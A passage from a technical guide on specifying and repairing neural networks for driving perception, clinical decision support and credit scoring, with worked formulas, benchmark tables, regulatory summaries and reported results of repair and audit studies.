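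−0.2 ≤ p(x_next) − p(x_now) ≤ 0.2

This compares the network's outputs on two different inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, the first version of the VNN-LIB format could not express properties that apply the same network more than once, and version 2.0, released in 2026, can. But a detector that misses the pedestrian in every frame is perfectly steady. The "within three frames" requirement from the first table needs its own constraint:

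max(p(x₁), p(x₂), p(x₃)) ≥ τ for any three frames in a row

The last kind of requirement ranks errors by their cost. Let n(i, j) be the number of objects of class i that the network labels as j, and C(i, j) the cost of each such error. The requirement is a ceiling on

total cost = sum of C(i, j) × n(i, j) over all pairs of different classes

Suppose a missed pedestrian carries a penalty of 100 and calling a car a van carries a penalty of 1. On 10,000 objects, one model misses 10 pedestrians and calls 50 cars vans, while a second misses 2 pedestrians and calls 200 cars vans. The first model is more accurate (99.4% against 98.0%), but its total penalty is higher (1,050 against 400). DistrRep, a search-based repair method, uses penalties of this sort to decide which errors to fix.

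The weights are a judgement about how much worse one error is than another. A limit on the weighted total would also let a repair offset one new missed pedestrian by correcting errors on 100 vans. Missed pedestrians should therefore have a separate limit that no other improvement can offset.

### Why properties start from pictures

All the image properties above start from a labelled picture, because no formula over pixel values defines a pedestrian. If such a formula existed, the car could use it instead of the network. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) point out more generally in *Prophecy* that neural networks learn from examples, often without the high-level requirements that engineers use to build other safety-critical software.

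A specification therefore depends on which pictures its writers chose. The 2026 competition included three small traffic-sign networks, with 905,000 to 1.8 million parameters. One classified 96.5% of German test images correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the Belgian and Chinese tests used only sign types also found in Germany. Each network's properties cover small pixel changes to three German images, so even if a verifier proved them all, the proofs would not apply to Chinese signs. A car whose operational design domain includes China needs properties that start from Chinese images.

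Engineers can also start from a simulator or a generative model, a network that produces images from a few settings. One benchmark joins such a generator to a network that estimates distance. The generator produces a camera image from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. The property requires the estimated distance to match the distance given to the generator, within a tolerance, over small ranges of all five inputs. Five inputs are far easier to search than thousands of pixels, and their ranges cover whole scenes instead of small changes to one photograph.

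The proof then applies only to images that the generator can produce. Four numbers cannot describe everything that varies in a street, and the proof won't cover a dark coat at dusk if the generator never draws one. When a counterexample shows an estimate that doesn't match the requested distance, the estimator may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place. In the second case, repairing the estimator would introduce an error.

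So the team also needs evidence that the generator or simulator is realistic. It could photograph pedestrians at dusk at measured distances, recreate the same scenes in the simulator, and check whether the network fails on the same ones. This matters in practice because the UN rules call for "credible testing" with virtual tools, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*.

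Gopinath and colleagues instead infer rules from the network itself. Their tool, Prophecy, records which neurons in a late layer are active for each of many inputs and learns patterns that go with a given answer. On handwritten digits, one pattern for "5" was right every time on test images and covered 78% of the fives. A pattern for "2" was right 94.7% of the time but covered only 18%. Such rules can help explain a network or monitor it in use, but they are a poor source of requirements for repair because they describe what the network already does. A network that misses all pedestrians in dark coats, for example, would yield no rule for recognising them.

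### What verifiers can check

The competition results show how large a perception property current tools can handle. In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved the property or found a counterexample for 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Many of those problems don't involve images, so the table gives the tool's results on four sets that do.

| Images and allowed changes | Network size (parameters) | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
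|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor objects, tiny camera movements | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits, slanted by a generative model | 342,000 to 855,000 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Generated road images, distance to the vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 (32 by 32 photographs in 100 classes), small pixel changes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The camera movements are roughly a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees, while a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between frames at ten frames a second. The benchmark also loses the advantage of having only one quantity that varies, because it records the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement, then lets all 5,376 values vary independently between those limits.

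The CIFAR-100 problems are deliberately difficult because the proposers removed those that a basic method could prove. An easier set would have given a higher success rate.

The competition includes larger or more modern networks only with concessions. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, came with 18 properties, some of which involve changing a single pixel. The proposers cut two vision transformers to two and three layers to make them manageable, and these classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly on a ten-class task.

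### From the network to the vehicle

Suppose a repaired detector provably meets the dusk requirement by finding every specified pedestrian no more than three frames after they come within 35 metres. If the tracking software ignores a new object until its seventh frame, the delay grows from 0.5 to 0.9 seconds. The car then needs 36.6 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h.

The same gap appears in time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed. At 35 metres and 13.9 metres per second, it is 2.5 seconds. A planner that brakes when time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds will start braking at 20.8 metres. That is too late to stop on the wet road, where braking alone takes 24.1 metres, even though the detector met its requirement. Other software may also misjudge the distance or fail to pass the right crop to the classifier. Conversely, one missed frame violates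 a strict perception property but may not affect the car's braking.

Checking the whole vehicle is harder because braking changes what the camera records next. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on verifying networks that locate key points in images, distinguishes competition-style checks of an isolated network from research on complete control loops. Some of that research assumes that another component has already turned the sensor data into quantities such as position and speed. The networks checked under this assumption are usually small and relatively easy to verify, but the assumption leaves out the perception errors that caused the dusk hazard.

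Engineers can also repair a network directly against a vehicle-level requirement. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOREPAIR*, did this for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind the one in front. Their requirement was

at every time from 0 to 50: gap ≥ 10 and speed ≤ 30

presumably in seconds, metres and metres per second. They score each simulated run by the worst value that it reaches of either gap − 10 or 30 − speed. A run in which the gap shrinks to 7 scores −3, and any negative score means that the run was unsafe.

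Even this short formula doesn't match its description. Lyu and colleagues describe the required gap as a constant plus the car's braking distance, but the formula contains only the constant. At 30 metres per second, a car needs more than 60 metres to stop, so the formula would allow a much shorter gap than the description requires.

The method works on one unsafe run at a time:

1. It finds the period in which the run breaks the requirement.
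2. It searches for a replacement stretch of acceleration commands, beginning no later than that period, that makes the run safe with little change to the original commands.
3. It reruns the simulation with the replacement and repeats the search if the car is still unsafe.
4. It adds the corrected run to the training data and retrains the controller.

The search usually finds several acceptable corrections, and Lyu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among them. The table shows the share of 1,000 test runs that were safe.

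| Controller | Before repair | Smallest safety margin | Closest to original commands | Random safe choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 10 neurons | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Three layers of 30 neurons | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |

Four of the six repairs made the car less safe. The worst raised the number of unsafe runs from 26 to 240 in 1,000, although every correction in the new training data was safe. The last step of the repair is ordinary retraining, which doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. Lyu and colleagues suggest trying another selection rule when one fails. That is reasonable, but a team that uses the test runs to pick the best of three rules needs new runs to measure how safe the chosen repair is.

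The best result still cut unsafe runs for the bigger controller from 159 to 33. Correcting the 1,800 unsafe training runs for that controller took about 280 hours of computing. Both networks are tiny, and the method assumes that the controller's decisions caused the danger. The method could not have fixed the missed pedestrian at dusk, because the controller received no input indicating that a pedestrian was there.

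In *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) train a second network to predict from range-sensor readings whether a robot is about to collide, which avoids rerunning the simulation for every correction. They then adjust the robot's controller until the predicted collisions disappear from its training samples. In a simulated hospital, the repair raised the share of test runs that reached their goal from 68.7% to 98.1%, and the share of safe moments from 74.4% to 97.8%. The repair can remove only collisions that the second network predicts, so this network also needs to be checked.

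## Writing the requirement for a clinical model

The requirement for a clinical model starts from its intended use, including which patients it is used on, the harm a miss or a false alarm would cause, and who acts on the output. For example, one hospital might use a network that detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays to move suspicious X-rays to the top of a radiologist's queue. Another might use it to send patients home without a radiologist looking at the X-ray. The weights could be identical, but the second hospital needs a much stricter requirement because nobody is left to catch a miss.

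### From the cost of an error to a threshold

Let f(x) be the probability of disease that the model gives patient x, and suppose it flags everyone with f(x) ≥ t. If a miss does M units of harm and a false alarm does F, flagging a patient whose true probability of disease is p does less harm than not flagging them when

p·M > (1 − p)·F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold t should be 1/51, or about 2%. If it is four times as harmful, t should be 20%. Clinicians have to choose these ratios, and the formula works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. The formula doesn't determine how many cases the model must catch at that threshold, so the requirement also needs a minimum level of performance.

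### What regulators expect a maker to show

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. It sets no general floor on sensitivity (the share of true cases a model flags) or specificity (the share of non-cases it doesn't flag). It recommends that makers set their own criteria before the study starts, justify them clinically, and judge the main result by its 95% confidence interval. Suppose a maker sets a floor of 95% sensitivity and the model flags 144 of 150 true cases. Its measured sensitivity is 96%, but the interval runs from about 91.5% to 98%, so the model fails because the lower end is below the floor.

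FDA also wants results reported separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment, because good performance in some groups can hide poor performance in others. Test data should generally come from hospitals that supplied no development data, and the draft suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites. If a clinician makes the final decision, the maker may have to compare clinicians' performance with and without the device.

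The draft isn't binding. FDA has a final version on its agenda, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. For generative AI, the agency has so far issued only a discussion paper. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper proposes stricter expectations for devices with more clinical significance and more autonomy, which is how the two hospitals above differ.

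Article 61 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the maker to specify and justify the level of evidence. Annex I requires software to perform repeatably and reliably in line with its intended use. The AI Act also requires the instructions for high-risk devices to state, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for.

Some clinical software falls outside the US device rules. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) describes the FDA's January revision of its guidance on decision-support software. Software that analyses a medical image cannot qualify for the exemption, so the X-ray model remains a device. A risk score based on routine vital signs might qualify if it only supports a professional's decision and meets the other criteria. A hospital using such a score still needs a requirement, but it may have to choose its own standard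 of evidence.

### Which requirements a proof can settle

Some clinical requirements depend only on the network, so a verifier can try to prove them for every permitted input. Others also depend on which patients are ill, and no formula over the inputs can determine that. The numbers in the table are examples.

| Requirement | Formal statement | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | 0 ≤ dose(x) ≤ 3 for every x in the permitted ranges | Proof |
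| Risk must not fall | f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ differs from x only in having a higher lactate | Proof |
| Mandatory referral | Output "refer" for every x that meets a referral condition | Proof |
| Sensitivity floor | Pr(f(X) ≥ t given disease and group g) ≥ 0.95 for every group g | Estimate on patients with the disease |
| Specificity floor | Pr(f(X) < t given no disease and group g) ≥ 0.80 for every group g | Estimate on patients without it |
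| Stability across sites | Sensitivity at any two hospitals differs by at most 0.03 | Estimate at each hospital |

### Limits on a dose or a device

A fixed dose limit rarely justifies repairing the network, because a runtime guard can enforce it. The guard is one line of code that lowers any output above the limit to the limit, and it is easy to check. Repair is more attractive when the guard would often have to change the output, since each change replaces the network's answer with a cruder one.

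Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, repaired a network that controls a powered ankle prosthesis. It reads sensors on the upper and lower leg and predicts the angle that the ankle should take. They tried three limits:

- **Range:** the angle stays between −14 and 24 degrees in walking tests, and never exceeds 10 degrees in simulation.
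- **Rate:** the angle changes by at most 2 from one output to the next, or 1.5 in a stricter simulation.
- **Conditional:** when the thigh angle is between −2 and −0.5 degrees, the ankle angle must be at most 1 or at least 3. A doctor might set such a rule for a patient whose joints a particular posture could damage.

The tool changes the weights of one layer, searching for values that keep the outputs close to the training data and meet the limit on each of 150 samples. The table gives average results on 2,000 other samples. The first number is the share of violations that each method removed, and the second is the share of samples that were safe before and became unsafe.

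| Limit | Repair | Retraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 99%, 0.09% | 98%, 0.65% | 97%, 0.95% |
| Rate | 98%, 0.19% | 98%, 0.28% | 88%, 2.47% |
| Conditional | 93%, 0.11% | 76%, 0.12% | 72%, 0.27% |

Retraining did nearly as well as repair on the first two limits, so the main reason to prefer repair is the conditional limit. The guarantee covers only the samples in the repair set, and 7% of the conditional violations outside that set remained. In a later ten-minute walking test on the prosthesis with the range and rate limits in place, the controller kept to both. This is a useful check on real hardware, but the only participant was a healthy volunteer who didn't need a prosthesis.

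The units of the rate limit also need care. Majd and colleagues write the limit as a difference between consecutive outputs but give its size in degrees per second. If the controller runs at 100 steps a second, as the sensors do, treating the number as degrees per step allows the output to change 100 times faster than treating it as degrees per second.

### Risk that must not fall

Suppose a model predicts the risk of dying from sepsis. Lactate in the blood rises when tissues are short of oxygen, so doctors may require that a higher lactate never lowers the score. With everything else fixed, a network might compute this score from the lactate level L, in millimoles per litre:

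f(L) = 2·max(0, L − 2) − 3·max(0, L − 4)

The score rises to 4 at L = 4 and then drops to 3 at L = 5, which breaks the rule. A network could learn this drop from accurate records if doctors treat patients with a lactate above 4 so urgently that fewer of them die. Changing the −3 to −2 keeps the score at 4 for every lactate above 4, which satisfies the rule. The repaired network may fit the hospital's records less well, but that is acceptable if doctors use the score to decide whom to treat, because the lower death rate depended on the treatment.

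Many measurements are harmful at both ends. Too little potassium endangers the heart, and so does too much. A rule that risk must never fall as potassium rises would force the network to treat the lowest values as the safest. The specification needs two rules with a gap between them. For any two potassium levels k < k′ and the same values otherwise,

f(k′) ≥ f(k) if both are at least 5.5

f(k′) ≤ f(k) if both are at most 3.0

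A clinician has to choose the two limits, and they may differ for patients with kidney disease.

"The same values otherwise" can also describe patients who cannot exist. If systolic blood pressure falls while diastolic stays fixed, it eventually drops below diastolic. A repair that must satisfy the rule for these impossible patients may lose accuracy on real ones without any benefit. Requiring systolic to be at least diastolic in the input set removes these cases, and verifiers can handle this constraint because it is a linear inequality.

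### Mandatory referral, and an audit of radiotherapy networks

A referral rule lists the conditions under which a clinician must take over. It also has to limit other referrals, or the model could simply refer everyone. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, use a complete rule of this kind. Their networks read eight numbers from a request for head-and-neck radiotherapy and decide whether it can go to automated planning. The request must go to a physicist if, and only if, at least one of these holds:

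- **Cap:** the dose that the target must receive is higher than the maximum allowed there.
- **Jaw:** so much of the jaw lies inside the target that the jaw must exceed its dose limit.
- **Spinal cord:** the dose limit for the cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- **Missing structure:** the request names a structure that nobody has outlined.

The jaw rule is the only one with two conditions. Up to 5% of the target may receive less than the required dose, so

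forced volume = jaw volume inside the target − 0.05 × target volume

and the rule applies when the forced volume exceeds 0.1 cubic centimetres and the target dose exceeds the jaw limit. If 17.8 cubic centimetres of jaw lie inside a target of 200, the forced volume is 7.8. A plan that has to give the target 66.5 gray (the unit of radiation dose) and the jaw no more than 53.1 is then impossible.

The main networks have two hidden layers of 16 ReLU nodes and 433 parameters in total. Nusrat and Nusrat used the training data to plant six kinds of flaw, and trained three networks with each kind and three with none. In four of the flaws, one rule applied in the training data only when another did too, so the network could ignore the first rule and still fit the data. The fifth moved the spinal-cord threshold by 3 gray. The sixth was a hidden trigger that sent requests with a missing structure to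 automated planning when the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the protocol and each network's weights, but no data or tools. It had to say whether the network followed the protocol and return the smallest edit that would correct it. It identified the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, including all 15 with a hidden rule or a moved threshold but only one of the three with a trigger. Its edits removed all 16 flaws. The table compares these edits with fine-tuning on 200,000 requests labelled according to the protocol, and counts regressions among 416,809 test requests.

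| Method | Flaws removed | Parameters changed | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's edits | 16 of 16 detected | 1 to 53, median 3 | None in 14 networks, 2 and 18 in the others |
| Fine-tuning on the original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114, median 3 |
| Fine-tuning at a constant rate | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538, median 32 |

Fine-tuning took seconds and also fixed the triggers, although its data included the failures it had to correct. The main advantage of the language model's edits is that they are small. A physicist can read and check a change to three parameters, and the rest of the network stays as the hospital approved it.

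Several edits were dangerous in a different way because they set weights to 100,000 or more. All of these failed when the researchers ran the network in 16-bit arithmetic, a less precise number format that many systems use for speed. In most of these cases the score became undefined, and the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. A specification should therefore state the number format, and the team should test the repaired network in it.

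The language model was also poor at recognising a correct network. Without being pushed for an answer, it judged two of five correct networks to be correct, and a third only tentatively. In another, it reported a flaw that did not exist and proposed an edit that made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It also missed a flaw in the four pilot networks that nobody had planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, these networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time.

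Simpler methods found the same flaws. A network that ignores a rule has weak weights on that rule's inputs, and a statistic measuring this identified the hidden rule every time. Comparing all 21 networks' answers with the protocol on about 400,000 requests took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. Nusrat and Nusrat expect formal verification would also do better on networks of this size, but didn't test it.

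These results provide little evidence about diagnostic models. The protocol specifies the right answer to every request, so the researchers could generate hundreds of thousands of labelled tests automatically, and a few lines of code could replace the network. No such protocol exists for reading an X-ray. Diagnostic networks also have millions of parameters, and their faults may be spread across many nodes, whereas every hidden rule and moved threshold the language model found was visible in individual nodes.

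Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, tried the same language model on full-size vision models with a limited number of test runs. The language model repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 healthy ones alone. But the vision models recognise everyday objects, and their faults were mechanical, such as reversed colour channels. On one type of network, the language model reported no fault when faults had lowered accuracy by one to three points, a loss that could matter a great deal in cancer screening.

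### How many patients a floor needs

Testing whether a model meets a minimum sensitivity or specificity requires data from real patients with known diagnoses. Suppose a model catches all n true cases in a test. If its real sensitivity were 95%, the chance of this would be 0.95 to the power of n. That chance is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so a team needs at least 59 cases without a miss to show, at 95% confidence, that sensitivity is above 95%. With fewer cases, the team can only claim a lower sensitivity or have less confidence in the claim.

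| True cases, none missed | Sensitivity shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% |
| 20 | 86.1% |
| 40 | 92.8% |
| 59 | 95.0% |

A single miss raises the requirement from 59 cases to 93. The FDA typically uses two-sided intervals, which allow only a 2.5% chance of error on the lower side, so the study needs 72 cases without a miss. Even a model with a true sensitivity of 99% has only a 55% chance of detecting all 59 cases, so a sensible study collects many more.

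Finding enough cases is much harder for small subgroups. If a group makes up 5% of patients and 1% of the group has the disease, a hospital must examine about 118,000 patients to find 59 cases in that group. It could search its archives for confirmed cases instead, but archives leave out the cases that doctors missed. Checking several groups requires more cases in each, because every check is another chance to pass a bad model. With five groups, a simple correction for this raises the requirement from 59 to 90 cases per group.

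Repair makes the shortage worse because it needs failing cases from the same group. If a team has 40 cases from a group and puts 20 in the repair set, a perfect score on the other 20 shows only that sensitivity is above 86.1%. The team can collect cases from more hospitals, report the weaker figure, or leave the group out of the intended use until it has better evidence. It shouldn't report only a combined figure for all patients.

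Stability across scanners has a similar problem. The direct test is to scan the same patients on two machines and require the scores to differ by no more than, say, 0.05, but the FDA acknowledges that repeated tests can be too harmful when they involve radiation. Comparing sensitivity between hospitals avoids repeat scans, but one hospital's patients may have more advanced disease, which is often easier to detect. A verifier can prove stability under a simulated change in contrast, but only around chosen images, as with the driving model.

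### Disputed labels

All these calculations assume that someone knows who is ill. The FDA asks makers to describe how they established the true diagnosis, how uncertain it is, and how much clinicians disagreed. Even rare diagnostic errors matter in a test that allows no misses. If 2% of the "true cases" are healthy, there is about a 70% chance that the 59-case test includes at least one of them, and a perfect model would fail by correctly leaving it unflagged. In a repair set, the same errors would train the model to flag healthy patients.

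Leaving out every disputed case makes the test too easy. A better specification requires the model to refer cases on which expert readers disagree, and limits the share of patients it may refer. The team then has to account for referrals when it reports sensitivity. If 100 patients have the condition, and the model refers 20 of them and catches 78 of the other 80, its sensitivity is 97.5% on the cases it answered but 78% if every referral counts as a miss. FDA recommends a worst-case calculation of this kind when software rejects images as too poor to read, because some of those images may just be difficult.

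### Shortcuts

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. A network can learn to detect the drain and will then do best on patients whose doctors have already found the problem. Suppose 80% of the cases in a test have a drain, and the network catches 99% of those but only 70% of the others. Its overall sensitivity is 93.2%, but its sensitivity is only 70% for patients without a drain, who need it most. The specification should therefore set a separate minimum sensitivity for these patients. Similarly, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes skin-cancer models that associate plasters with harmless moles, because most photographs with plasters showed harmless moles.

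Few hospitals record which X-rays contain a drain. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model to look for such shortcuts in a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. A second network breaks the image model's internal values into 12,288 features. The method keeps the 120 that best separate X-rays of collapsed lungs from the rest, and the language model picks out those that aren't evidence of disease. These features then serve as approximate labels.

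Teams can also write a property against a shortcut directly. If x_drain is the same X-ray with a drain added, the property is

|f(x_drain) − f(x)| ≤ 0.05

and image generators can now produce such pairs. *RoentMod* (2025) alters real chest X-rays in this way, and its results suggest that leading diagnostic models may rely on shortcuts. As with generated road images, the generator itself may be wrong, so a radiologist should check a sample of the pairs before a repair.

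Removing a shortcut can lower a model's validation accuracy even when it improves accuracy on balanced data. *MIMM-X* (2025) trains networks to detect fluid around the lungs without relying on factors such as age and sex. An ordinary network scored 85.4% on the validation set but only 57.4% on a set labelled "Inv.", presumably because the misleading associations are reversed there. The new method scored 81.7% and 70.2% on the same two sets. A repair rule that allows accuracy to fall by at most one percentage point would reject this improvement if the team measured accuracy on the validation set. The team should apply the rule to a balanced set instead, where accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.9%.

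Some teams train only a small classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained image model, so they cannot change most of the network. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) addresses this case by correcting the classifier for the much higher rate of the disease among patients with drains, without changing the image model.

### Repair on real medical images

*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repaired image classifiers on six medical tasks. The method finds the layers that most affect each error and calculates a change to those layers' weights. It restricts the change to directions that barely affect how the layers respond to 500 "anchor" images that the model already classifies correctly. The table shows how many errors the method fixed and the change in accuracy on separate test images, in percentage points.

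| Task (test images) | Errors fixed by X-Edit | X-Edit | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (3,421) | 14 of 14 | −0.36 | −0.94 | −0.29 |
| Skin lesions (2,005) | 92 of 93 | −1.00 | −4.04 | −0.30 |
| Abdominal organs (17,778) | 3 of 3 | +0.23 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Retina (400) | 38 of 38 | −0.50 | −3.50 | +1.50 |
| Liver scarring, most advanced stage against the rest (141) | 11 of 11 | −5.68 | −29.8 | −11.35 |
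| Liver scarring, earliest stage against the rest (141) | 8 of 8 | −4.25 | −56.74 | −1.42 |

X-Edit did much less damage than fine-tuning, and it needs only a stored summary of the anchor images, which helps when a hospital cannot share them. Retraining kept more accuracy on four of the six tasks, though it fixed only half the errors on the last one.

Liu and colleagues describe their method as giving mathematical guarantees, but these apply to the anchor images. Accuracy on other patients fell on five of the six tasks. On the first liver task, the repair fixed 11 errors, but the model got eight more of the 141 test images wrong than before. If the fixes had carried over to similar patients, test accuracy should have risen, and only the organ task shows any sign of that. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed disease from false alarms, so these results cannot show whether a repaired model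 meets a sensitivity floor.

Another 2026 paper, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, claims that its method achieves high performance with a single cleaned example. That would greatly help a hospital with few failing cases for a repair set. But the hospital would still need 59 other positive cases, all detected by the repaired model, to show that the model's sensitivity is above 95%.

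## Writing the requirement for a credit model

A credit model scores loan applications, and the lender approves applicants whose score reaches a cut-off. A wrong refusal harms the applicant, while a wrong approval costs the lender money and can leave the borrower with a debt they can't repay. Lenders must also obey discrimination law, which varies by country and type of loan and is in dispute in the United States.

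### US law in late 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have used their rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the detailed rules in Regulation B. The Act applies to business loans as well as consumer loans, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

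For nearly 50 years, Regulation B covered both disparate treatment (treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic) and disparate impact (unjustified harm to one group from a neutral rule). In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The amended regulation took effect on 21 July 2026.

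The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. In the Court's view, a discrimination law does so if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to intentions, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The CFPB finds no such wording in ECOA. Its opponents reply that the Court used ECOA's phrase "on the basis of" when it first recognised disparate impact, in a 1971 employment case. They also cite a section of the Fair Housing Act that the Court read as covering disparate impact in 2015, although it doesn't mention effects either. The CFPB answers that the Court barely explained that part of its ruling, and that a closely connected section of the housing law does mention effects, while nothing in ECOA does.

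Two lawsuits challenge the change. Fair-lending groups and two companies that analyse credit models filed the first in Washington on 27 May. They didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, and written arguments will run until 12 January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The amended regulation was still in force in early November (Legal 500, 2026, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments*).

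Lenders still can't ignore disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows such claims, and so do some state laws. A state attorney general alleged disparate impact at Earnest. A bank that offers both mortgages and personal loans therefore needs a group requirement for at least part of its business.

Regulation B also requires lenders to explain refusals. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application, and either give the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The April rule left this duty unchanged.

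### EU law

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. It requires lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay, and forbids discrimination on grounds that include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. The assessment may not use sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, or information from social networks. If the lender processes personal data automatically, the applicant can ask for an explanation of the assessment and for a person to review the decision.

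Separate EU directives on race and sex forbid indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the lender can justify it objectively. Companies that only sell credit scores may also have duties to applicants, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a score can itself be an automated decision under data-protection law if the lender relies on it heavily.

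The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply in addition to these laws. Both the Act and these laws let the lender choose the exact fairness formula and its limit.

### Individual fairness

Let x be an applicant's data, P the set of protected attributes and N the set of all the others. The model f approves x if f(x) ≥ 0. Ma and colleagues define the applicants similar to x as

S(x) = every x′ that differs from x in at least one attribute in P and equals x in every attribute in N

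If sex is the only protected attribute and has two recorded values, S(x) contains one person, who has the same file but the other sex. If age is also protected and has 50 possible values, S(x) contains 99 people.

An applicant x is a discriminatory instance if some x′ in S(x) gets the opposite decision:

f(x) ≥ 0 and f(x′) < 0, or f(x) < 0 and f(x′) ≥ 0

For example, if a woman scores −0.1 and a man with the same file scores 0.2, both are discriminatory instances.

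A model rarely needs repair to meet this exact definition, because the lender can remove the protected attribute from the model's inputs. In the US, Regulation B's official commentary allows a scoring system to use age as a variable, but no other protected characteristic. A model that follows this rule already meets the exact definition for race and sex.

The relaxed definition also allows small differences in the other attributes:

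S(x) = every x′ that differs from x in at least one attribute in P and has |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ εⱼ for every attribute j in N

Here εⱼ is the largest difference that still counts as small. Ma and colleagues apply this idea to German Credit, a public dataset of old bank loans, by treating applicants as similar if their credit amounts differ by at most 100 and their other unprotected attributes match. A woman who asks for 2,000 German marks and a man who asks for 2,080 should then get the same decision.

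A lender has to be careful about where it applies such a rule. Suppose two amounts count as similar if they differ by at most 100 marks. A woman asking for 2,000 must then get the same answer as a man asking for 2,100, who must get the same answer as a woman asking for 2,200, and so on. If the rule held for every possible applicant, the size of the loan could never affect the decision.

The lender can avoid this by requiring the property only around a list of real applicants, as Ma and colleagues do with a repair set of 100. It can also use fixed bands, such as 2,000 to 2,099, though people on either side of a boundary may then get different answers. Another option is to limit the change in the score:

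|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ 0.05 for every x′ in S(x)

The score can then change gradually with the amount. If f(x) is at least 0.05, the model also approves every similar applicant, and if f(x) is below −0.05, it refuses every similar applicant. The lender can send the cases in between to a human underwriter.

### Group fairness

Group fairness compares outcomes across whole groups. The simplest measure is the ratio of approval rates, with the higher rate on the bottom:

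Pr(approve | group B) / Pr(approve | group A) ≥ 0.8

If a lender approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B, the ratio is 0.75 and the model fails.

The limit of 0.8, or four-fifths, comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 for hiring and promotion. Under those guidelines, agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. Lenders use the limit as a rough screen, although it has no official standing in lending. A ratio of 0.75 is a reason to investigate, but a lender can still face a claim with a ratio of 0.85.

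The ratio can also mislead. With only 20 applicants in each group, 12 approvals against 9 give the same 0.75, but a difference of three approvals could easily be due to chance. With approval rates of 98% and 80%, the ratio is 0.82 and the model passes, yet it refuses group B ten times as often as group A.

A second kind of measure compares error rates between groups. The model must approve a similar share of the people in each group who would repay, and a similar share of those who wouldn't. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A would repay, but only 50 of 100 in group B. In both groups, the model approves 70% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. It meets the requirement, although it approves 60 applicants in group A and 45 in group B.

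| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 56 of 80 | 35 of 50 |
| Approved, wouldn't repay | 4 of 20 | 10 of 50 |
| Total approved | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

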